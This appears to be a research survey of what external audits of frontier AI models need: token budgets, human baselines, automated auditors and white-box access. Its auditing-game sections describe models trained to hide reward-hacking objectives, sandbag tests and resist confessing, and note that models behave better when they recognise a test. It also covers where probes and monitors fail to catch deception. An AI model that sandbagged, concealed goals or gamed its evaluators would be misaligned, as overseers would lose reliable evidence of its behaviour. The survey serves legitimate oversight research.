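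Some ways of using tokens work better than others. Letting a model submit more than once added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, and 90% of that gain came within 3 to 14 submissions. Several short attempts worked best on questions the model answered without tools, and helped least where an agent had to build on its own earlier work in a computer environment.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and nine when it was not. Auditors should test under whichever condition more closely resembles the threat. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, whereas someone designing a chemical may have no safe way to find out. The study also gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. Its scores are therefore closest to what a model could achieve for a user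 who can recognise a correct answer.

### When more tokens don't help

A model that often reaches its token limit may not do much better with a higher one. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but raising the limit substantially barely improved its success rate. The model seems to have used the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution.

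The evaluators worked this out by simulating a range of token limits and, for each one, counting a task as solved only if the model had finished within it. Auditors can do the same with a single set of long runs, because a run that succeeded after four million tokens would have failed with a limit of two million. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the auditor can report it as a lower bound and say how fast it was rising.

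*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied this method to both attack and defense in computer security. On Cybench, which tests attack, success rose with the money and tokens available for each attempt. On BOTS v1, which tests defense, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost less to run than some lower-scoring models. If this pattern holds generally, a low-budget audit will measure a model's defensive skill fairly well but underestimate its skill at attack, which is more dangerous than underestimating its skill at defense.

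Better preparation by skilled staff can partly make up for a shortage of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its hacking tests, meaning the tools and instructions around the model, and performance rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. But two weeks may be most of the time an auditor has before a model's release, and the improvements may not work as well on the next model.

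### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million.

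The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at an estimated usage cost of $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas.

If an auditor had set the same task with a budget of $1,000, the money would have run out after 36 minutes at an even rate of spending. The model began with an extensive literature review, so it might still have been reading by then. The auditor would have recorded a failure, and a reader could easily have concluded that the model could not find serious flaws in new cryptography.

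A cheap search that succeeded might also have been lucky. One successful search doesn't show how often a $1,000 attempt would succeed or how often a $100,000 attempt would fail. To estimate either rate, an auditor would need to test several targets and pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Ten $100,000 searches would cost $1 million, two and a half times the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation.

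Splitting the budget among several agents working at once may have mattered as much as its size, because a single agent could have rejected the central idea and stopped there. The idea came from two agents that had both started to investigate it. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work and persuaded the first.

Anthropic's second result involved a different kind of failure. Researchers asked the same model to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs ended without a result because the model declared the problem too hard and stopped trying, so a larger budget would not have helped. A researcher then wrote that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. After a few more messages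 of encouragement and about a billion output tokens in all, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The work also cost about $100,000, and the attack doesn't threaten the full cipher.

Checking the answer then became the slowest part. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it in full on a weakened example. Auditors who test for abilities at the limits of human knowledge should prefer tasks whose results can be checked by running them, or budget for experts who can judge the results.

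### The cost of human comparisons

Auditors usually interpret a model's score by comparing it with what people can do. METR expresses this comparison as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. To calculate the time horizon, METR needs tasks of many lengths and people to attempt them.

Long tasks are hard to supply. In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite to include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By the end of February, METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66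 hours. Running the same tasks more often would have barely narrowed that range, because the suite had too few tasks that were difficult for the model.

METR published new measurements of public models in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that are estimated to take people much longer. Longer tasks make it easier to distinguish between strong models, but measuring how long people take on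 them costs more.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the cost of timing people could grow. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks, three people attempt each one, and they earn $100 an hour:

| Length of each task | Cost of human attempts | Working time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $72,000 | 1 day |
| 80 hours | $720,000 | 2 weeks |
| 800 hours | $7.2 million | 20 weeks |

If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year, and an auditor who wants to measure how long humans take on tasks at the limit of models' ability will move down one row of the table about every 13 months. The cost in the last row is close to METR's whole reported budget for 2025. The measurements in that row also take longer than the gap between many model releases, and free tokens from a developer would not reduce the cost or the time.

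Estimating the human times is much cheaper than measuring them, but less accurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. Estimated times are therefore probably good enough for following a trend, but poor for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Even the trend could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

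People who will work without AI are also becoming harder to find. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, but some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. This probably made the measured effect too small, and METR now considers the method unreliable.

Tasks that depend on judgment are also a problem because no program can mark the answers. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to read each open-ended submission, so staff time limits the number of attempts long before tokens do.

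### Automated auditors

Automated auditing is meant to relieve that shortage of people. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as a model finding evidence of fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model then sets the scene, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use, adapting over many turns to what the target does. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis this way with only minutes of hands-on work.

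Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has also used it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests more realistic. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Version 3.0 separates the auditor model from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

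The cost of a run depends on the models and the length of the conversation. Suppose the auditor and the target are both Claude Fable 5.2, each starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and they exchange 30 messages of 500 tokens each way. With caching, each model costs about $1. A judge running the same model adds about 30 cents, for a total of about $2.30. A thousand such conversations would cost about $2,300, the price of 23 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Long reasoning before each message or large simulated files could raise the cost several times over, but no human team could hold a thousand long conversations for even that much.

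Most of the evidence on how the results compare with those of human auditors is indirect. Anthropic tested its pre-deployment auditing methods on models it had trained to sabotage the company and found that the methods could catch an overt saboteur, though a model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

Automated auditors are probably best at covering many situations that somebody has already thought of. Deciding which situations matter is a different skill, and METR's researchers found no use for the evaluations that models designed. The Hugging Face investigation suggests the same, since the AI agents' first search for deception missed the faked command outputs.

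Running more conversations won't correct for a target model that recognises the test, just as it won't with ordinary sampling. METR calls sampling behaviour with tools such as Petri the simpler part of finding out what a model would do in practice. The harder part is dealing with models that behave better when they notice a test. For this, METR is considering using highly realistic simulations, looking for signs of test awareness in a model's reasoning or internal activity, and studying real incidents.

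### Whether automation narrows the gap

Developers can run the same testing tools as external auditors with far more compute. Whether this leaves auditors behind depends on how findings grow with compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to what testers can get out of a model, and the developer has 100 times the auditor's compute. The auditor is then 20 points behind. If both adopt a new tool that needs a tenth of the compute for every test, each gains 10 points and the gap stays the same.

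Once the developer's curve flattens, further spending yields few new findings, and cheaper tests let the auditor catch up. Automation should therefore narrow the gap most for behaviour that appears readily in short conversations. It will narrow the gap less for long hacking tasks, where every model in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison was still improving after 50 million tokens.

Besides having larger budgets, developers can use unreleased models as auditors, while outsiders may have to use weaker public ones. In a monitoring experiment, METR had one model try to catch another doing a hidden side task, and found that detection depended on the two models' relative strength. If the same is true of auditing, outsiders' tools will be least effective against the newest model, which is usually the one that most needs an audit.

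Developers can also train against a public test. Anthropic had Claude autonomously train models to improve their results on several public benchmarks of alignment failures. This is legitimate research and may produce better models, but a good score on published scenarios is less informative once a developer has optimised for them, because the improvement may not extend to other situations. An outsider who runs the default scenarios after the developer has done so at 100 times the scale will probably find little new.

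Outside auditors get more from automation if they write their own scenarios and keep them private. They can spend staff time choosing situations the developer may have overlooked and let the software run the conversations. Even the default scenarios are useful for checking a developer's claims. If a company reports misbehaviour in 2% of 100,000 conversations, an auditor who runs 1,000 under the same conditions, for about $2,300, should see about 20 cases, give or take nine. Forty cases would be strong evidence that something differs between the two tests.

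## When deeper access can stand in for compute

An auditor who can't match a developer's compute may be able to learn more from each query with deeper access. Suppose the auditor wants to know how likely a model is to answer "yes" to a question. If the true probability is 70%, an auditor who sees only outputs needs 84 queries to estimate it with a standard error of five percentage points, while one who can see the model's word probabilities needs only one. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the first auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes", while the second still needs only one query to learn the probability.

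The saving is this large only when the answer is short and the auditor knows which words to look for. A model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion each time, so the auditor still has to sample the reasoning. An agent that takes 50 steps can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

### The argument over black-box audits

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs face five problems:

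- A model can receive so many different inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.
- Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, for example the model without its filters.
- The results depend on which questions the auditors choose, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.
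- Explanations of a model's decisions are often wrong, including those the model gives itself.
- Auditors learn little about how to fix what they find.

White-box access helps with these problems partly because it saves compute. It lets auditors calculate gradients, which show how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of about 150,000 numbers. An outsider who changes them one at a time needs about as many queries to learn which changes push an image classifier towards a mistake. Calculating a gradient gives the same information and takes roughly as much compute as three queries. This is why Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

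Gradients save less compute on language models because auditors can't change a word by a tiny amount. A gradient can only help them choose which substitutions to try. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal values directly, which also takes less computation because the gradient passes through fewer layers.

Auditors can also save compute if they can train the model further. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but training on a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. An auditor can therefore look for a dormant ability without finding a prompt that reveals it. If the developer also shares its training code and settings, the auditor doesn't have to repeat tests that may have taken weeks or months.

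White-box access can also provide evidence about prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect examples, but white-box access also lets them train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't distinguishing between conservative and liberal users, although a better classifier might have succeeded.

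Soon afterward, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) by mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, argued that all five points were wrong. The auditor uses all the available historical data, rather than guessed inputs, to see how a system has treated real people. In mathbabe's view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out why. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. The auditor also considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense, and doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

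This reply is strong for a system that has made decisions about people for years, such as one that allocates medical care. It is much weaker for an unreleased frontier model, which has no such history, and for failures that have never happened. It also leaves open what to do about a developer who adjusts the model's answers to known test questions. But mathbabe is surely right that an auditor can report a problem without knowing its cause, so black-box access may be enough for audits that only check outcomes.

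### Searching for planted flaws

Auditing games provide some evidence on how much access helps. In these games, researchers train a model to have a flaw, and teams who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. The model pursued high scores from its training process instead of doing what the people training it wanted.

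*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that access to the model's weights and training data was enough for one team to succeed, while the team with only API access failed.

The result favours deeper access, but only one team had black-box access, and it could have failed for other reasons, such as having less suitable skills. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data. If the training data revealed the objective, an auditor who asked only for the weights would lack the access that mattered.

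Access to internals helped much less in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, and classified only one of five models correctly. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts did not expose the sandbagging models. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values, correctly indicated sandbagging in one model. But they also raised false alarms about distracting behaviours that the opposing team had planted, so the auditors found the probes' results hard to trust.

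Games between people are hard to repeat because the players can't forget the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They tested each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of about 11,600 investigations.

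| What the agent could use | Correct guess among the ten |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one unusual way of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of tests by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The unusual prompting methods had the model begin its answer with chosen words, continue a raw text, or write the user's next message. They made no difference when the agent had to use them unaided, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where the text-continuation tool was available, the agent never called it. When another model supplied the prompts, the same methods became the most successful in the study.

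White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering, one of these tools, alters a model's internal numerical values to push it towards honesty. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

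In this study, more queries helped more than deeper access did. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that breaks internal values down into recognisable concepts, and in 15 when another model wrote prompts for text continuation.

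An ordinary chat interface doesn't offer some of these prompting methods, so an auditor needs the developer's permission to use them, but this is a much smaller request than access to the weights. A stronger agent might make better use of white-box tools, since Haiku 4.5 often had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

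### How to measure what one resource is worth in another

These games compare a few fixed sets of tools. Goyal and colleagues instead vary access, data and compute together, in seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as the difference in how a model treats two groups.
2. Choose a score for how accurately the auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe that turns the information available to the auditor into an estimate.
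4. Choose the resources to study and several amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves connecting the combinations that achieve the same score.

A level curve connects the combinations of queries and access that give an audit the same score. Suppose an audit with 100 queries and access to internal values scores as well as one with 2,000 queries and no such access. Both lie on the same curve, so an auditor can trade one resource for the other without lowering the score. If the curves run parallel to the query axis, more queries don't improve the score.

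Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the correct answers can draw these curves. Auditors would use the results to decide what to ask for. The scores are also lower bounds, because someone might invent a better method that uses the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues use two scores, mean absolute error and AUROC. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. If three estimates are off by +0.02, −0.03 and +0.01, the mean absolute error is 0.02. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates two groups, such as lies and honest answers. In that case, it is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

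They applied the method to three tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Compute (parameters in each part of the probe) | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| Score | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

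In each task, the lowest level of access covered only the model's answer. The next added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (stages of its internal calculation) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The probe gained another part with each level. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

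#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap here is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained each of the 1,650 classifiers on its own artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for it. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and ran the final test on 253 others.

Data and compute mattered more than deeper access. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's answers, so the hidden layers can add little once the auditor has seen enough answers.

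How much compute helps depends on whether the auditor uses a probe. An auditor could instead subtract one group's average prediction from the other's. If the predictions are split evenly between yes and no, the typical error is about 0.08 with 100 queries and 0.01 with about 6,400. At one cent per query, 6,400 queries cost $64, and this method needs almost no computing power.

#### Detecting manipulated answers

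In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another. The auditor has to work out which responses are genuine. Goyal and colleagues required the substitute query to produce the opposite prediction with similar confidence, and otherwise to resemble the original as closely as possible.

When the auditor saw only predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a plain "yes" contains no sign of which input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that would reveal the switch.

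More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped, so neither could replace access.

The amount of access needed also depended on how careful the developer was. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues substituted the most similar query with the opposite prediction, without matching the model's confidence in the original. The model's confidence in these substitutes was unusually low, so its numerical scores alone were enough to detect nearly all of them.

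Auditors of real products could also send the same question through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, though only after the model's release. The experiment did not include this option.

#### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A false answer counted as a lie if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the user's message and the answer, but not the instructions.

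This table shows the average AUROC for the four models with the largest probe:

| Information available | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

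Access to a single hidden layer improved the probe's score more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. It also did slightly better with 1,000 transcripts and word probabilities than with 3,000 transcripts and no word probabilities.

Deeper layers added little on average, and a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. But full access helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the text alone gave a score of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would have been too strict or too lax for Mistral, depending on the rule's purpose.

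Rare lies are hard to find even with a probe whose AUROC is 0.98. If the probe's scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate will catch about 72% of lies. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 answers will produce about 72 correct flags and 1,000 false ones.

The results were much worse for kinds of lie that weren't in the probe's training data. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to such a question. In a third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberate wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

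More access and more data sometimes lowered scores on new kinds of lie. On deliberate wrong answers, the score for Llama was 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie at every level of access that included hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned to recognise the effect of the instruction to deceive, rather than lying in general. Auditors are usually looking for lies that nobody has collected examples of, so they should probably expect a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

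### How far these results apply to frontier audits

In this study, "compute" means the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, not the tokens an agent uses or the cost of running the audited model. Its finding that compute added little to lie detection therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that hacking scores keep rising over tens of millions of tokens.

The small classifiers are also far smaller than frontier models, with only 865 parameters each. One part of the largest fairness probe is about 230 times the size of the classifier it is applied to, whereas in the lie-detection task, Llama is more than two million times the size of one part of the largest probe. Conclusions about probe size may not carry over from one task to the other, let alone to a frontier model.

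The lie-detection results probably also overstate the value of hidden layers, because the black-box auditor is a very weak probe. Goyal and colleagues give it only a compressed count of the word fragments in each answer, without their order. In one transcript, Llama lies that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish, and the probe contains no geographical facts to check this against. A real auditor could ask another language model whether the statement was true, which would probably catch most lies about simple facts without access to hidden layers. Compute would then replace access, but the study can't detect this because even its largest probe is too small to store such facts.

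Fact-checking doesn't work when a model lies about what it knows or intends, because the auditor has nowhere to look up the answer. Access to hidden layers may be more valuable in these cases. It helped raise the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen's false denials of knowledge, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on Llama's.

The study suggests that more queries can make up for limited access only if the answers contain the information an auditor needs. The answers contained it in the fairness task but not in the manipulation task, where more queries were useless. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for each type of audit specify access, data and compute together.

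### What white-box work costs

White-box work can take very little compute once an auditor has access. Goyal and colleagues obtained the internal values for the lie-detection task by running existing transcripts through each model once. For Llama's 5,432 transcripts, this took 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), which cost less than $4 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Training one set of probes for all levels of access took about three minutes on average.

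Mapping every combination cost much more. The main runs for the three tasks used about 3,700 GPU-hours, or $11,000 at the same price, excluding failed and earlier attempts. An auditor who only wants to apply a known method doesn't need to repeat this work.

Agents produce much longer transcripts, which makes white-box work harder. Suppose the Hugging Face investigators had wanted to read the internal values behind all 1,300 transcripts, and each transcript had five million tokens, as assumed earlier. Running those 6.5 billion tokens through a model once would cost $52,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price for input. If the model's layers were as wide as Llama's, the values from just one layer would take up about 106 terabytes. Compressing each token's values to 256 numbers, the size Goyal and colleagues used for each answer, would reduce this to about three terabytes. A developer could manage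 these amounts, but they would be large for a nonprofit with three investigators and six days.

Building white-box tools takes skilled staff. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output too long and noisy for their agent to use, so they had to develop several stages of filtering, which they tested on 12 of their models. They could use a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already trained for Llama. For an unreleased proprietary model, only the developer is likely to have one, and an auditor would need more compute and time to train another.

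Deeper access also creates risks for developers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote access could expose a model to theft or tampering, including by hostile states. They prefer on-site evaluation but in March 2025 described it as unfeasible. METR's researchers have since worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that site visits are possible, although the Hugging Face investigators still couldn't query the main model involved.

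Auditors can do white-box work without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. In a related arrangement, auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one. This protects the weights, but auditors have to trust the developer to run the right model and return the true results.

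### Three proposed levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | Possible use |
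|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and filters that can be switched off | System prompt, topics excluded from training, list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, further training on the auditor's data, responses of the filters | Detailed description of the company's own test methods | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
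| AL3 | Internal values, gradients, full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the audit |

Even AL1 would give auditors much more access than ordinary customers get, and more time than the week or so that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

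Deeper access also creates risks. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers. Permission to train the model further could help a malicious evaluator misuse it, and leaked notes on how to defeat its filters could help others do the same. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and controlled interfaces can probably keep these risks manageable.

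They also note that word probabilities can help make up for a short audit, because the auditor needs fewer samples to get statistically significant results. But they warn that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable" in general. Even an auditor with the full training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outputs. Similarly, in the manipulation task, extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only predictions. Auditors also usually need more time to make use of deeper access.

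Word probabilities are probably the most useful addition in AL2 for an auditor with few credits. They reduce the number of queries needed without requiring new tools or access to the model's internal layers. They help least with long agent tasks, where the auditor still has to spend credits on every step.

None of the three levels specifies a number of queries or tokens. An auditor could receive everything in AL3 but only $1,000 in credits. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that would pay for about 20 attempts at a hacking task, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

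## When a clean result from a small audit misleads

An auditor who can afford only twenty attempts at a hacking task will often find nothing alarming. The charge that underfunded audits give false assurance concerns what happens next. It has four steps:

1. A small audit has low detection power, so it will probably miss a serious flaw.
2. The auditor, having found no serious flaw, reports none.
3. Readers give that report about as much weight as they would give a thorough audit.
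4. They relax precautions that they would otherwise have kept.

Simple arithmetic can show how much weight a clean result should get, but there is little evidence on how much weight readers actually give it.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw after new evidence comes in. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious flaw, and let *w* be the audit's detection power. Suppose also that the auditor never reports a flaw that isn't there. A sound model then always gets a clean result, and a flawed one gets it with probability 1 − *w*, so

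P(flaw | clean result) = π(1 − *w*) ÷ (π(1 − *w*) + 1 − π)

If a model has a 20% chance of having a flaw before the audit, a clean result from an audit with 30% power lowers that chance to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94). With 90% power, a clean result lowers it to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). Both figures assume that the audit never reports a flaw that isn't there.

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean audit with 30% power | After a clean audit with 90% power |
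|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are flawed. Audits with 30% power catch 60 of the flawed models and pass 940 models, 140 of them flawed. Audits with 90% power catch 180 and pass 820, 20 of them flawed. Anyone who mistakes the weak audit for the strong one underestimates the risk that a passed model is flawed about sixfold. A reader who accepts a 5% risk needs an audit with at least 79% power.

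To have a 30% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries, an auditor needs to run about 3,600 queries. A 90% chance takes about 23,000. At ten dollars per query, a plausible price for an agent task, the two audits cost $36,000 and $230,000. If neither audit finds the failure, both auditors can truthfully write "we found no serious flaw", and readers may not be able to tell from that conclusion which audit was larger.

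Six or seven small audits with 30% power each are together about as likely to detect a flaw as one audit with 90% power, if each audit's chance of missing the flaw is independent of the others. In practice, auditors share benchmarks and tools, so a second team will tend to miss what the first team missed.

A clean result from a weak audit is still some evidence of safety. Whether the audit does more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it. If developers would have released all 1,000 models anyway, the weak audits stop 60 flawed ones. If a regulator would have kept restrictions on every model but lifts them after a clean result, the same audits lead to restrictions being lifted on 140 flawed models. The false-assurance argument is therefore strongest when passing an audit allows something that would otherwise be withheld, such as a release or an exemption.

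The 30% and 90% figures are only illustrations. An auditor can calculate a test's power to detect a failure that occurs at a given rate on given prompts, but not its power to detect flaws that nobody thought to look for. Games with planted flaws come closest to measuring the latter, and in the sandbagging game described earlier, the auditors classified only one model in five correctly.

### Whether readers make this mistake

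People often neglect sample size. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, because small samples vary more, but 53 of 95 students thought the two would record about the same number. This result may not apply to ministers reading AI audits, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with them. It would be easy to show people the same clean conclusion with different budgets behind it and ask how likely a serious flaw is.

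*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on eight of ten expert interviews. Two of the experts indicated that policymakers, short of time and technical knowledge, tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. A policymaker who reads that way will probably see the conclusion and miss the number of queries.

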